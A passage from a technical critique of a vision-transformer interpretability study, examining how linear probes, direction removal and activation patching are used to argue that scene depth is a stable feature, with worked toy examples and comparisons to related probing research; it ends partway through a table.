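The error rose by between 49% and 165%, depending on the layer. He reports that removing one of ten random directions instead changed the error by less than 1%. He concluded that scene depth is concentrated in a single direction and called this his strongest result.

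The result follows from how a linear probe makes its prediction, w · h + b, where b is a constant. Since h′ has no component along w, w · h′ is zero, and the probe outputs b for every patch of every photograph. The toy probe from the introduction has a constant of 0.5 and predicts 3 metres for the chair and 6 for the wall. After the removal, it predicts 0.5 metres for both, with a mean error of 4 metres.

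The rise in error therefore depends on the constant. Suppose a block moves both toy states by −8 along the probe's direction. A refitted probe has the same weights but a constant of 4.5, and again predicts 3 and 6 metres. With the direction removed, it now predicts 4.5 metres for both patches, so the mean error is only 1.5 metres, even though the states contain the same information about distance as before the shift.

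After the removal, each probe outputs a constant, and Sanghavi tested all the probes on the same photographs. The errors of 1.305 metres at layer 6 and 2.291 metres at layer 5 therefore differ only because the two constants differ. Sanghavi suggests that the small increase in error at layer 6 may mean that scene depth is spread over several directions there, but the increase doesn't support this interpretation.

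The layer-6 figure also shows that the larger increases mean little. If one constant prediction has an error of 1.305 metres, the best constant does at least as well. A probe with no information about the image could therefore predict that constant and do at most 49% worse than the best probe's 0.875 metres. The increases of 83% at layer 8 and 162% at layer 5 are larger than a total loss of information would cause.

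Removing random directions is a weak control because it would hardly change the output of almost any probe, whether scene depth lies along one direction or fifty. In 768 dimensions, the cosine between w and a random direction is typically about 1/√768, or 0.036. Even so, the paper's table contradicts the figure of less than 1%. The error rose from 1.127 to 1.228 metres, or 9%, at layer 0 and by 1.6% at layer 6.

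Sanghavi also removed the direction gradually at layer 8. He found that the error increased smoothly, and argued that it would have changed erratically if the probe had learned an arbitrary direction. With a fraction α of the component removed, however, the prediction is

b + (1 − α)(w · h)

As α goes from 0 to 1, each prediction moves in a straight line from its original value to b. The error for one patch therefore follows a straight line or a V, and an average of such curves has no jumps and cannot fall again once it starts to rise. A probe trained on shuffled distances would therefore also give a smooth curve.

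Training a new probe after the removal would properly test whether scene depth lies along one direction. If it does, the new probe would do no better than predicting a constant. If the new probe's error stayed near 0.875 metres, the other 767 dimensions would hold the same information. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports a case in which removing a probe's direction affected the model's behaviour but did not erase the property. It also used a stricter random control, choosing directions along which the states varied about as much as along the probe's.

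A linear probe that outputs one number always reads one direction, however many directions hold the information. Zhou and colleagues instead had their probes score 256 ranges of distance, so each probe could use up to 256 directions. They then kept only the most important directions. In the first 11 of DINOv2's 24 blocks, eight directions did nearly as well as all of them. When the probe read four layers together, it needed at least 64 directions to reach its full accuracy.

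This suggests that scene depth occupies several directions in some ViTs. But the models differ from Sanghavi's in size and training, and some of the extra directions may only help the probe separate its 256 ranges. Zhou and colleagues also found that accuracy collapsed when they removed the important directions and left the probe unchanged. The test's design partly guarantees this result, as in Sanghavi's test.

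### Patching the direction in 20 pairs of photographs

Sanghavi chose 20 pairs of photographs that differed as much as possible in scene depth. As in the toy example with the chair and the wall, he replaced only one component of photograph A's states with photograph B's. This was the component along the direction of the probe at layer L. He then used the probe at a later layer T to read the predicted scene depth.

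The paper describes the patch effect as 1 by construction when read at the patched layer, but gives no formula for it. This description fits the definition used so far, which divides by the difference between the layer-T predictions for the two photographs. Dividing by the difference between the layer-L predictions would also give 1 there. If both probes predict distance accurately, the two versions give similar results, because both denominators are close to the true difference in distance. The results can differ more in the early layers, where the probes are poor.

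| Patched layer | One layer later | Two layers later | Four layers later | At layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.121 | 0.050 | 0.016 | 0.006 |
| 5 | 0.535 | 0.323 | 0.166 | 0.057 |
| 8 | 0.764 | 0.399 | 0.181 | 0.181 |
| 11 | 0.483 | – | – | 0.483 |

Sanghavi drew three conclusions:

- The ViT partly derives scene depth again at each layer. If the residual stream carried it passively, he argues, the effect would stay near 1.
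- Patches in the middle layers persist most strongly. He describes early directions as "fragile statistical correlations easily overwritten by subsequent attention blocks" and middle-layer directions as "stable geometric features".
- The layer where the probe is most accurate has the longest causal reach, because a patch at layer 8 still has an effect of 0.181 at layer 12, while a patch at layer 1 has an effect of 0.006.

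The comparison at layer 12 is uneven because the patch from layer 8 has passed through four blocks and the patch from layer 1 through eleven. Four blocks after each patch, the effect is 0.181 for layer 8 and 0.016 for layer 1. This gap is smaller than the one at layer 12 but still a factor of 11, so the difference between early and middle layers does not depend on the choice of end point.

Most of that gap opens in the first step, where the effect of the layer-1 patch falls by 88% and that of the layer-8 patch by 24%. In the second step, the losses are much closer, at 59% and 48% of the remaining effect. The layer-1 direction therefore differs in some way from whatever the probe reads one block later. If early directions were only fragile, we might expect the losses to stay very different for longer.

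The probes at layers 5 and 8 are equally accurate, so probe accuracy cannot explain why the effect after one block is 0.535 for layer 5 and 0.764 for layer 8. The difference nearly disappears with depth. The effects are 0.323 and 0.399 after two blocks, and 0.166 and 0.181 after four. It is therefore doubtful whether the effect of layer 8 persists through more blocks at all.

Each number is an average over 20 pairs, and the paper gives no spread or confidence interval for the patch effects, so a gap of 0.015 could easily be due to chance. Chance is much less likely to explain the gap between 0.121 and 0.764, although a few patches with nearly equal distances in the two photographs could distort an average of ratios.

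### What passive carrying predicts

Sanghavi's argument depends on the premise that passive carrying gives an effect near 1. The rotating toy network showed that the effect can be 1 even when later blocks have cancelled most of a written vector. The simplest possible case shows that passive carrying also does not always give an effect near 1.

Suppose the blocks between layers L and T write nothing, so that every state stays exactly as it was. Let D be the state of photograph B minus the state of photograph A, and let u and v be the directions of the probes at L and T, both of length 1. The patch adds the vector (u · D)u. The later probe registers only the part of this vector that lies along v, which is (u · D)(u · v). The full difference between the photographs along v is v · D, so

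patch effect = (u · D)(u · v) / (v · D)

The lengths of the later probe's weights cancel. The effect is 1 if u and v are the same direction, but it need not be 1 otherwise.

Redundancy can make it very small. Imagine that a state has eight coordinates and every one of them holds the scene depth. The state is (3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3) for photograph A and has eight sixes for B. The probe at layer L reads only the first coordinate, while the probe at T averages all eight. Both predict the distance perfectly. The patch changes the first coordinate of A to 6, and the later probe reads

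(6 + 7 × 3) / 8 = 3.375 metres

The patch effect is 0.375 / 3 = 0.125. The formula gives the same value, with u · D = 3, u · v = 1/√8 and v · D = 24/√8.

That is close to the 0.121 that Sanghavi measured one block after layer 1, even though no block in the example has overwritten anything. The patched value of 6 is still in the first coordinate and would stay there through any number of idle blocks. A low effect is therefore compatible with perfect passive carrying and cannot refute it, though the example does not show that ViT-B/16 stores eight copies of scene depth.

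If the two photographs differ equally along u and v, the formula reduces to the cosine between the probes. Effects of 0.121, 0.535 and 0.764 would then correspond to angles of about 83, 58 and 40 degrees. Sanghavi doesn't report the angles between his probes, so readers can't tell how much of the decay they would explain.

### Why neighbouring probes may read different directions

Two probes can differ even if trained on identical states. When several directions hold the same information, many sets of weights predict equally well, and which set a probe learns depends on details of training. Gradient descent also changes weights very little along directions in which the states barely vary, so part of a probe's random starting weights can remain after training.

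Suppose the probes at L and T share a useful part s, and each also has a leftover part of the same length as s. The leftovers are at right angles to s, to each other and to the difference D. Each probe correctly predicts a difference of s · D between the two photographs. But the earlier probe's leftover makes up half of the squared length of the patched direction and doesn't affect the later probe's prediction, so the patch effect is 0.5 even with no block in between.

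These weights resemble what *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) calls dead weight, a large weight on a direction that has almost no causal effect in the network. The paper links the problem to probes trained without regularisation, a penalty that keeps weights small. Sanghavi used a penalty, but it was weak.

A probe may also put weight on a direction for reasons unrelated to how the network stores the feature. Suppose the first coordinate holds scene depth plus brightness, and the second holds brightness alone. A probe then needs weights of 1 and −1 to recover scene depth. With a brightness of 2, an image patch 3 metres away has the state (5, 2) and one 6 metres away has the state (8, 2). These states differ only in the first coordinate, but the probe's direction includes both. Patching the first state along that direction to raise the probe's output from 3 to 6 adds (1.5, −1.5), which gives (6.5,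 0.5) instead of (8, 2).

The probe now reads 6 metres, as intended. Suppose the next block uses a copy of the brightness stored elsewhere to subtract 2 from the first coordinate. The two original states become (3, 2) and (6, 2), and the patched state becomes (4.5, 0.5). A new probe that uses only the first coordinate reads 4.5 metres, so the patch effect is 0.5, even though everything the patch added is still in the residual stream.

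*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the two directions in this example a filter and a pattern. The filter is the probe's weights, the direction from which a concept is easiest to read. The pattern is the direction in which the states move when the concept changes. Researchers can estimate a pattern by subtracting the average state of one group of inputs from that of another, such as nearby patches from distant ones.

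In language models, filters and patterns can point in very different directions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compared them for 150 probes in two models and found median cosines of 0.30 and 0.23. It also trained each probe five times on overlapping sets of examples. The least similar pair among the five had a median cosine of 0.82 in one model and 0.84 in the other, while the differences between average states had a median cosine of 0.99. Some of the change in a probe's direction therefore comes from refitting the probe, not from the network.

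As a control, Sanghavi could train two probes on layer 1 of ViT-B/16 from different random starts, patch along one probe's direction, and read the result with the other probe before any later block runs. If the effect were already well below 1, part of the reported decay would come from differences between the probes. Running the same control at layer 8 would show whether middle-layer probes are more reproducible.

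He could also calculate a passive baseline for the real network from states and probes he already has. If the later blocks ignored the patch and wrote what they wrote for photograph A, the state at layer T would contain the added vector (u · D)u unchanged. The effect would then be

(u · D)(u · v) / (v · D_T)

where D_T is the difference between the two photographs at layer T without any patch. An effect below this baseline would show that the blocks responded in a way that reduced the patch's influence on the reading. An effect above it would show that they reinforced it.

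### What the rest of the state contributes

A patch effect of 0.121 is easier to interpret when compared with the effect of everything the patch left unchanged. Working on language models, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) proved in *Whose Effect Is It?* that the effects of separate parts of a state approximately add up to the effect of the whole if the parts are orthogonal.

The total is known exactly for a complete layer. If a researcher replaces all 197 states at layer 1 with those of photograph B, every later state is the same as in an ordinary run on B, and the patch effect is 1. The depth direction and the remainder of the layer therefore satisfy

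effect of the direction + effect of everything else ≈ 1

"Everything else" means the other 767 dimensions of each patch token and all of the class token. Patching the layer-1 direction has an effect of 0.121 at layer 2, so everything else accounts for about 0.88 of the reading there. One block after layer 8, everything else accounts for about 0.24. In the example with eight copies, the contributions sum to exactly 1, with 0.125 from the patched coordinate and 0.875 from the other seven.

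The sum is approximate in a real ViT because LayerNorm, attention and the MLPs are not linear. The error is largest when the patched component's effect depends on the rest of the state, which the patch leaves at photograph A's values. For example, a block might use a distance cue only when other parts of the state indicate a floor. These errors grow with the difference between the photographs, and Sanghavi chose pairs with the greatest contrast in scene depth. Running each pair in both directions and averaging the results would cancel the largest error term.

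Tanyel and Ayvaz checked the approximation at the final state of 13 language models. The predicted effect of replacing the whole state was typically within 4% of the true effect. But only a normalisation step and the output layer follow that state, so the check provides little evidence of how accurate the approximation is for patches that pass through several blocks of a ViT.

Even as an estimate, 0.88 changes what the layer-1 result means. The layer-2 probe depends mostly on parts of the layer-1 states that the layer-1 probe did not read. Block 2 may have calculated scene depth from those parts and cancelled the patched component, which is Sanghavi's interpretation. Alternatively, those parts may already have held distance information that the layer-2 probe reads. The patch effect would be low in both cases.

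It is also risky to describe a patch effect as "the share of scene depth that survives", because the sum rule only requires the effects to total 1. One part can have an effect above 1 if the others have a negative combined effect. This matters most for directions trained to change a model's output, and Sanghavi's directions were not trained to do that.

### Limits of the experiment

Sanghavi lists several limitations. He used few photographs, all of indoor scenes, and outdoor scenes have different distances and cues. Averaging over a patch hides any detail smaller than 16 pixels. He studied only one ViT with one kind of training. Scene depth may also occupy several dimensions, in which case removing one direction underestimates the signal.

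The removal test shows that the direction matters to the probe, not that the ViT uses scene depth to classify images. He concedes this in the limitations, where he writes that the test by construction removes what the probe reads. This contradicts his claim in the discussion that the random directions rule out circularity. He never measured what a patch does to the class scores, which he would have to do to find out whether the ViT uses scene depth.

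The patching experiment has fewer controls than the probes do. It doesn't include a patch along a random direction, a patch of the whole state, or a patch in the network with random weights. A patch of the same size along a random direction would show how much any small change affects a later probe. A whole-state patch would check the normalisation, because patching the complete layer has to give 1.

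Patching several directions at once would be the most informative addition. If scene depth at layer 1 is spread over eight directions that later blocks leave unchanged, patching all eight should raise the effect from around 0.12 to nearly 1. If later blocks overwrite scene depth, the effect should stay low. Zhou and colleagues found that the 16 most important directions for scene depth in DINOv2 were very similar across three separately trained probes, so a set of directions may also be easier to reproduce than a single probe's weights.

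The experiment does not separate the effects of attention from those of the MLPs. Sanghavi attributes the overwriting to "subsequent attention blocks", but each step between his measurements includes both sublayers. The 88% loss between layers 1 and 2 could come from the attention sublayer of block 2, from its MLP, or from the change of probe.

Tanyel and Ayvaz patched a state but kept every later head's attention weights fixed at their values from the unpatched run, so the patch could not change which tokens the heads attended to. In six small language models, patches of whole states kept 90% of their total effect under this restriction. Applied to the scene-depth patches, this method would show whether the decay depends on changes in the attention weights. It would not isolate the MLPs, because the heads would still pass on the patched content of the tokens.

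## Why middle-layer features may outlast early ones

When Sanghavi patched the scene-depth direction at layer 1, 12% of the effect remained one block later, compared with 76% for the same patch at layer 8. At least five explanations could account for this gap, and several may be true at once. Some concern the network and others the probes.

The layer where a new probe predicts a feature most accurately need not be the layer where changing the feature has the longest-lasting effect on readings in later blocks. Sanghavi's probes predict scene depth equally well at layers 5 and 8, but a patch at layer 8 has the larger effect one block later. A peak in probe accuracy can even be a bad sign for persistence, because the remaining blocks make the feature harder to read.

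### Weak proxies in the early layers

Layer 1 may encode little about scene depth. A probe there can still predict depth fairly well from properties that correlate with distance, such as the patch's height in the image. This would explain why, before block 4, probes on the trained network do little better than probes on a network with random weights.

If the patch takes each value from the same grid position, height can't differ between two photographs, so the difference it transfers must come from something else, such as brightness. Suppose the first coordinate of a state holds height, the second holds brightness, and the probe's weights are (3, 1). The states are (1, 0) in photograph A and (1, 1) in photograph B, so the probe's readings differ by 1 because of brightness alone. Swapping the component along the probe's direction adds (0.3, 0.1) to A's state. The reading now matches B's, but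 the patch has mostly changed the height coordinate, which was the same in both photographs. A later probe that reads real distance cues along another direction would show no effect, even if every block left the patched vector unchanged.

Object boundaries and scene depth can be used to test whether weak proxies cause the early fading. Sanghavi scored his boundary probes by average precision, which measures how well a probe ranks image patches on a boundary above the rest (1 is perfect). The probes reached 0.817 at layer 3, compared with 0.597 on random weights, so they detected something the network had learned. If weak proxies are the cause, an activation patch along the boundary direction at layer 3 should last. For scene depth, activation patches at layer 4 should last much better than those at layer 3, because the probe's error falls most between those layers.

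Weak proxies could plausibly explain the near-total loss after layer 1, but they don't explain the gap between layers 5 and 8, where the probes are equally accurate.

### Larger updates in the early blocks

In ViT-B/16, the sublayers' updates to the patch tokens are larger, relative to what the skip connections carry, in the first half of the network than in the second. Large updates may cancel a vector written in an early layer. They can also lower the patch effect while leaving the vector intact.

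Suppose photographs A and B differ by 1 unit along the scene-depth direction at layer 1. Block 2 then uses information from other image patches to add 4 units to that difference. An activation patch at layer 1 reproduces only 1 of the resulting 5 units, so its effect at layer 2 is 0.2, even though block 2 has erased nothing.

This explanation should apply to every feature, so the boundary and scene-depth directions should fade at about the same rate when researchers patch both at the same early layer. Random directions should also last longer when patched at middle layers than at early ones, provided that researchers patch a similar share of the state's length and measure the result along the patched direction.

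Smaller updates may help middle-layer features persist, but they are evidently not the main cause, since the losses don't stay small in the later blocks. Sanghavi's layer-8 patch loses a larger share of its effect in block 10 than in block 9, and a patch at layer 11 loses 52% of its effect in block 12.

### Several rounds of attention for a global property

To estimate how far away a plain wall is, a ViT needs evidence from elsewhere in the image, such as the size of the furniture or the lines where walls meet the floor. One attention sublayer can collect these cues from distant patches, but combining them may take several, because the network has to detect the edges before it can use how they converge. Once a token holds a usable value for scene depth, later blocks may be less likely to change it.

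The order in which features become readable supports the first half of this explanation. Average precision for boundaries, a local property, rises from 0.456 at layer 0 to 0.817 at layer 3 and then gains only 0.016 by layer 5. The largest improvement for scene depth comes in block 4. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* found that the region of the image that influences a token grows much larger midway through the network. However, some heads in the lowest layers already attend across the whole image, so lack of access to distant patches can't be the only cause of the delay.

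There is much less evidence that later blocks preserve a value once it is fully computed. The ViT is trained to classify images, and scene depth is at most a means to that end. Sanghavi himself suggests that after layer 8 the representations specialise for classification and lose spatial detail, which would make later blocks more likely to overwrite depth.

If a feature persists because the model has finished computing it, boundaries should persist from about layer 3 and scene depth from about layer 5, where their decoding curves level off. If early features are instead overwritten because early blocks make larger updates, both should start to persist at the same layer.

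Masked autoencoders (MAEs), ViTs trained to reconstruct hidden parts of an image, allow another test. Zhou and colleagues compared an MLP probe that reads one patch at a time with a decoder that combines patches. Using the decoder raised the share of accurate distance predictions from 63.9% to 70.2% for the large MAE, but only from 93.3% to 94.8% for the DINOv2 model of the same size. The decoder is also a more powerful model, but the MAE's larger gain suggests that more of its distance information remains spread over several patches. If so, the MAE's middle-layer patch features should fade faster than DINOv2's.

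### Phases of similar layers

A code for scene depth may also last as long as the blocks keep doing similar work. Jacobs and colleagues found that a ViT's layers fall into contiguous phases of similar states. A direction that one block preserves may well survive the next block in the same phase, but a different kind of update begins at the phase boundary and may rewrite that direction. Middle-layer patches could then last longer because the next boundary is further away.

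Sanghavi's numbers allow a rough check. The best way to divide the 12-block DINOv2 into three phases is to end them at layers 7, 10 and 12. If his ViT had the same boundaries, the losses should be greatest when a patch's effect passes from layer 7 to 8 or from layer 10 to 11.

| Patched layer | Interval | Boundary crossed | Average loss per block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Layer 5 to 6 | No | 47% |
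| 5 | Layer 6 to 7 | No | 40% |
| 5 | Layer 7 to 9 | Yes | 28% |
| 8 | Layer 8 to 9 | No | 24% |
| 8 | Layer 9 to 10 | No | 48% |
| 8 | Layer 10 to 12 | Yes | 33% |

Each percentage is a share of the effect left at the start of the interval. Intervals that cross a phase boundary show no extra loss, and the 88% loss after layer 1 happens inside a phase.

But Sanghavi's ViT learned from class labels and DINOv2 did not, so their boundaries may differ. A proper test would require finding the boundaries in Sanghavi's model, then comparing patched features that pass through the same number of blocks, some within a phase and some across a boundary. Only the phase explanation predicts a sudden drop at a fixed layer regardless of the feature patched.

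### Similar directions in neighbouring probes

Even if no block responded to a patch, the patch's measured effect would depend on the angle between the earlier and later probes. Neighbouring probes may have more similar directions in the middle layers than in the early ones, which would make a middle-layer patch seem to last longer.

One reason to expect this is that the training data largely determine the probe's weights when scene depth accounts for much of the variation in the states. When the signal is faint, as at layer 1, the random starting weights have more influence. Similarly, in Zhou and colleagues' DINOv2 probes, the most important directions were reproducible across random starts, but those that added little to the predictions were not.

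Probes that rely on weak proxies can still be stable. For example, two probes at layer 1 could both rely on brightness and have almost the same direction. Training several probes on that layer would help separate the two explanations.

Researchers could also use the patched layer's own probe at every later layer. The patch effect would then be exactly 1 at any patched layer if the blocks in between wrote nothing. If the gap between layers 1 and 8 disappeared, the angles between probes would have caused it. If the gap remained, later blocks would have to be the cause, either because they responded to the patch or because they added new differences between the photographs.

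### Why patch tokens can get worse at the last layer

Sanghavi's scene-depth probes have 13% higher error at layer 12 than at layer 8, and average precision for boundaries falls from 0.803 to 0.617. He concludes that the classification head discards spatial information. But in a ViT that classifies from the class token, the patch tokens from the last layer never reach the head.

Training adjusts a network by following the gradient, which measures how the loss would respond to a small change in each number. Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) explain in *The Explainability Illusion* that changing a patch token at layer 12 cannot change the loss, so the token's gradient is zero and the weights of block 12 learn only through the class token.

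Block 12 still updates the patch tokens, using a query matrix trained only to compute the class token's query and an MLP trained only on the class token's state. These updates are a by-product of that training, so they can disturb the scene-depth direction without affecting classification.

The patch tokens at layer 11 do affect the loss, because the class token attends to them in block 12. *CODI* (2026), a paper on training ViTs without labels, works out how strongly. For one attention head, the class token's output is

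z = π₁v₁ + π₂v₂ + …

where vᵢ is the value of token i and πᵢ is the attention weight on it. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to z, then

gradient for vᵢ = πᵢ g

gradient for the attention score of token i = πᵢ (vᵢ − z) · g

The gradient that reaches a patch's value is proportional to the patch's attention weight, so a patch with a weight of 0.001 gets a fiftieth of the gradient that a patch with a weight of 0.05 gets. In a classifier that uses only the class token, the patch tokens at layer 11 affect the loss only through the class token's attention to them. If the class token's heads give little weight to a patch of plain wall, training constrains that patch's token only loosely, even at layer 11.

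#### What happens to tokens outside the loss

Tokens without a gradient don't have to deteriorate much, because the skip connections still carry their states from layer 11. Schaffer and colleagues applied the classification head to individual patch tokens and measured the share of images in which patches on the object scored higher for the correct class than the background did. In one ViT-B/16, this share fell from 98.4% at layer 11 to 93.8% at layer 12. In another version of the same architecture it fell from 98.4% to 88.0%, and in a third it rose slightly. The last block can therefore degrade the patch tokens without erasing the information they held, at least about class.

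*Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* compared ViTs that classify images from a class token with ViTs trained without one. The latter classify from the average of the last layer's patch tokens, so every one of those tokens contributes to the loss. In these models, a last-layer patch token's similarity to the input pixels was much less specific to its own position, but a single patch token predicted the image's class far better than one in the class-token models.

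Training the last-layer patches directly on the image label therefore seems to replace some of their local content with content shared across the image, while leaving them outside the loss keeps them more local. Sanghavi's interpretation would suggest the opposite, since his model leaves them outside the loss. But similarity to pixels is not the same as information about distance, and nobody seems to have repeated his scene-depth probes on a pooled model.

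Image labels can still change patch tokens indirectly, through the blocks before the last. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026), the highest-scoring patches in a supervised ViT-B/16 were mostly background, and their features were strongly correlated with the class token. Masking more than half of the patches, starting with the highest-scoring ones, did not reduce accuracy. The paper's explanation is that information about the object had spread into the background tokens. The high background scores seem to conflict with Schaffer and colleagues' finding that object patches score higher, although the two papers use different scores. If this explanation is right, patch tokens may lose some local content well before layer 12.

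Sanghavi's tables skip layers 9 to 11, so they don't show where the loss happens between layers 8 and 12. The error at layer 11 would help to settle this. If only the last block causes the loss, scene-depth error should stay near its layer-8 value through layer 11 and jump at layer 12. If earlier blocks replace spatial detail with class information, the error should rise from layer 9 onwards.

#### A comparison of CLIP and SigLIP

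Models that answer questions about images also provide some evidence. They usually pass the patch tokens from one late layer of a ViT to a language model. In *Seeing Before Answering*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried every layer in two such systems. Another layer worked better than the default, the second-to-last, in 13 of 14 combinations of model and task.

One system uses CLIP, whose training loss is computed from the class token. CLIP's best layers were between 20 and 23, never the last layer, 24. The other system uses SigLIP, which was also trained to match images with captions but normally has no class token, so its loss has to use the patch tokens. SigLIP's last layer, 27, was best on five of the seven tasks. On questions about distance and three-dimensional layout, accuracy was 83.2% with that layer and 82.0% with the default layer.

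The no-gradient argument predicts this pattern. But the two systems also differ in their language models and training data, and most of the gains were only one or two percentage points.

### Which layer gives the best readings

In models other than class-token classifiers, a decline in the last layers can have other causes. DINOv2's last-layer patch tokens do receive a gradient, because training compares them with those of a second network. Yet Zhou and colleagues found that scene depth was best decoded three layers before the end.

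Two studies tested how well scene depth can be read from different layers of DINOv3, Meta's successor to DINOv2, using the same set of indoor photographs. *DINOv3* (2025), the report that introduced the model, tested the 7-billion-parameter version, and *Last-Layer-Centric Feature Recombination* (2026) tested a smaller one. The table shows which layers gave the best depth readings in each study.

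| Model | Scene depth | Other properties |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, 12 blocks (Sanghavi) | Layers 5–8 | Boundaries at layer 5 |
| DINOv2-L, 24 blocks (Zhou and colleagues) | Layer 21 | Surface orientation at layer 18; object labels at layer 24 |
| DINOv3-L, 24 blocks (*Last-Layer-Centric Feature Recombination*) | Improves towards the last layer | – |
| DINOv3, 40 blocks (*DINOv3*) | Around layer 32 | Image class improves towards the last layer |

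Scene depth peaks later in the self-supervised models than in Sanghavi's classifier, even relative to the number of blocks. In the largest DINOv3, the middle layers were only slightly better than the last. Zhou and colleagues also tested an MAE and iBOT, whose training combines elements of DINOv2's and the MAE's. Surface orientation again peaked early in both, but scene depth and object labels had no clearly separate peaks. Training therefore affects where a property is easiest to read, including whether it peaks in the middle layers.

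The steady rise in the smaller DINOv3 is less certain. *Last-Layer-Centric Feature Recombination* fitted a separate linear regression to each photograph, with all 1,024 numbers in a token as inputs. At full size, a photograph in this dataset has only about 1,200 patches, so a good fit could be due to chance unless the researchers tested the regression on other patches. The paper also measured how well similarity in scene depth between photographs matched similarity in their states, and this agreement rose towards the last layers too.

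Zhou and colleagues' other measure also needs care, because it may overstate how much scene depth fades late in the network. They trained one probe on four layers of DINOv2 at once and calculated each layer's share of the probe's squared weights. Layer 18 had 36.7% and layer 24 had 10.3%. But the norm of DINOv2's states grows from layer to layer, and a probe needs smaller weights to read the same signal from states with a larger norm. Unless the probe normalises the states first, some of the drop may come from this growth.

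#### Image classes and unfamiliar data

The best layer for predicting an image's class depends on how much the test images resemble the training images. In *Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) probed the class token of a supervised ViT-B on 11 datasets. The last layers did best on familiar kinds of images, but the middle layers did better on noisy or otherwise unfamiliar ones. When the researchers trained the whole network further on a dataset, the last layer became the best for that dataset.

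In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026), Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues extended the comparison to 15 models and 18 datasets, with almost 90,000 probes. This time they averaged the patch tokens and left out the class token. The best layer again moved earlier as they corrupted the images more heavily. In the 307-million-parameter versions, choosing the best layer and the best point within its block raised average accuracy from 66.0% to 70.4% in the supervised ViT, from 78.0% to 80.4% in DINOv2 and from 79.8% to 81.5% in DINOv3. These gains are upper limits, because they used the test results to choose where to probe.

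The activations of an MLP's hidden units gave the highest accuracy in 64.8% of the 270 combinations of model and dataset, while the residual stream after the MLP did so in 5.9%. In the earlier study of ViT-B, the hidden units were best on 7 of the 11 datasets, and the MLP's output, before it is added to the residual stream, was worst on 8. For sketches, the highest accuracy at any layer was 34.9% from the hidden units, 33.0% from the residual stream and 28.5% from the MLP's output.

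The MLP's hidden layer is four times as wide as the residual stream in ViT-B, which may partly explain why features are easier to decode there. But the next block receives only what the MLP adds to the stream, so a feature can be easiest to decode from hidden activations that are not themselves passed on.

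## What persistence under patching says about a feature's geometry

Sanghavi calls middle-layer directions "stable geometric features", but each of his patches moves a state along a single straight line, and a feature can have a stable geometry that a single line can't describe.

### A direction, a subspace or a curved set

At least three kinds of geometric object could be stable across layers:

- A direction: one unit vector d gives the feature's value as x · d plus a constant. It is stable if the same d still gives the value at later layers.
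- A subspace: the feature occupies several dimensions, such as a plane. It is stable if the feature stays within those dimensions, even if it turns inside them.
- A curved set: the states for different values lie along a curve or surface. It is stable if the values keep their order and spacing, allowing for a rotation.

The toy network that turns every state by 40 degrees has no stable direction, but its plane is a stable subspace.

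The angle of a curve in an image is a natural candidate for a curved set, because turning the curve through 360 degrees returns it to its starting position. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* measured how SAE features that detect curves respond as a curve turns. In the second layer of the supervised ViT, each detector responded at one angle, and together the detectors covered all angles.

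Suppose a ViT stored the angle φ as the point (cos φ, sin φ), so that the possible states formed a ring. Photograph A has a curve at 90 degrees, with the state (0, 1), and photograph B has one at 0 degrees, with the state (1, 0). Patching only the first coordinate from B into A gives (1, 1). A probe along that coordinate then gives 1, as it does for B, so the patch effect is 1. But no curve produces the state (1, 1), which is 41% further from the centre than the ring is.

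If each detector takes the dot product of the state with the point for its own angle, the detectors for 0 and 90 degrees both read 1. The detector for 45 degrees reads 1.41, although neither photograph has a curve at that angle. Patching both coordinates together gives (1, 0), the correct state for B.

Because a ViT's calculations are continuous, slowly turning a curve through 360 degrees traces a closed loop of states. The curve detectors' responses don't show that this loop is a flat ring, and it may bend through many dimensions. On a flat ring, detectors for opposite angles have opposite directions, and patching two dimensions is enough to change the angle. If eight detectors had directions at right angles to one another, a patch would have to cover all eight directions to change the angle. Comparing the average states for many angles would show the loop's shape.

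Position detectors are another example. In early layers, they respond to particular rows, columns or single patches of the grid. In later layers, they respond to broader areas, probably because attention mixes information between tokens. Detectors from all the layers together cover the whole grid, and the researchers suggest that the ViT keeps a complete representation of position throughout the network. That would require the detectors in each layer to do so on their own. If they do, the representation of position is stable even though the individual detectors change.

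Scene depth runs from near to far without returning to its start, so a straight line is a reasonable first guess for how the states are arranged, though they could also lie along an arc. If they do, a linear probe would measure position along a straight line through the arc, and a patch along that line would push the state off the arc.

### The steps from a lasting effect to a stable feature

To conclude from Sanghavi's patches that scene depth is a stable geometric feature, we need four steps:

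1. The effect of a middle-layer patch lasts.
2. The network therefore carries the patched direction forward.
3. That direction is the feature "scene depth".
4. The feature is therefore a stable geometric object.

The effect of the layer-8 patch does last for one block, after which 76% remains, but after four blocks only 18% remains.

Sanghavi writes that the ViT partly rederives scene depth at each layer, and calls this "active maintenance". This interpretation makes it harder to argue that the network carries the direction. If the blocks rederived depth from the rest of photograph A's state, they would restore A's distances and shorten the patch's effect, so a long-lasting effect is evidence against this kind of maintenance. Active maintenance is compatible with a long-lasting effect only if the blocks read the patched direction itself and write its value again.

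### Patches that work through an unused pathway

A patch can also have an effect through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed this with a small network that copies a number x to its output. It has three hidden units with the values

h = (x, 0, x)

and the output is

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

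The first unit varies with x, but changing it doesn't affect the output. The second unit could change the output, but it is always 0. x affects the output only through the third unit.

Suppose x is 3 for photograph A and 6 for photograph B. Patching A along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) adds (1.5, 1.5, 0) and gives the state (4.5, 1.5, 3). The output is now 2 × 1.5 + 3 = 6, the same as for B, although the third unit still holds 3. Because the photographs differ in the first unit, patching along this direction also activates the second.

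Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, a language model. In their task, a sentence says that Mary and John went to a store and that John gave a bottle of milk to someone, and the model should complete it with "Mary". To patch the information about which name comes first, the researchers trained one direction in the hidden units of an MLP that contributes little to this task and another in the residual stream. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the correct name each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

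| What the patch replaces | Preference removed | Wrong name predicted |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden units of the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
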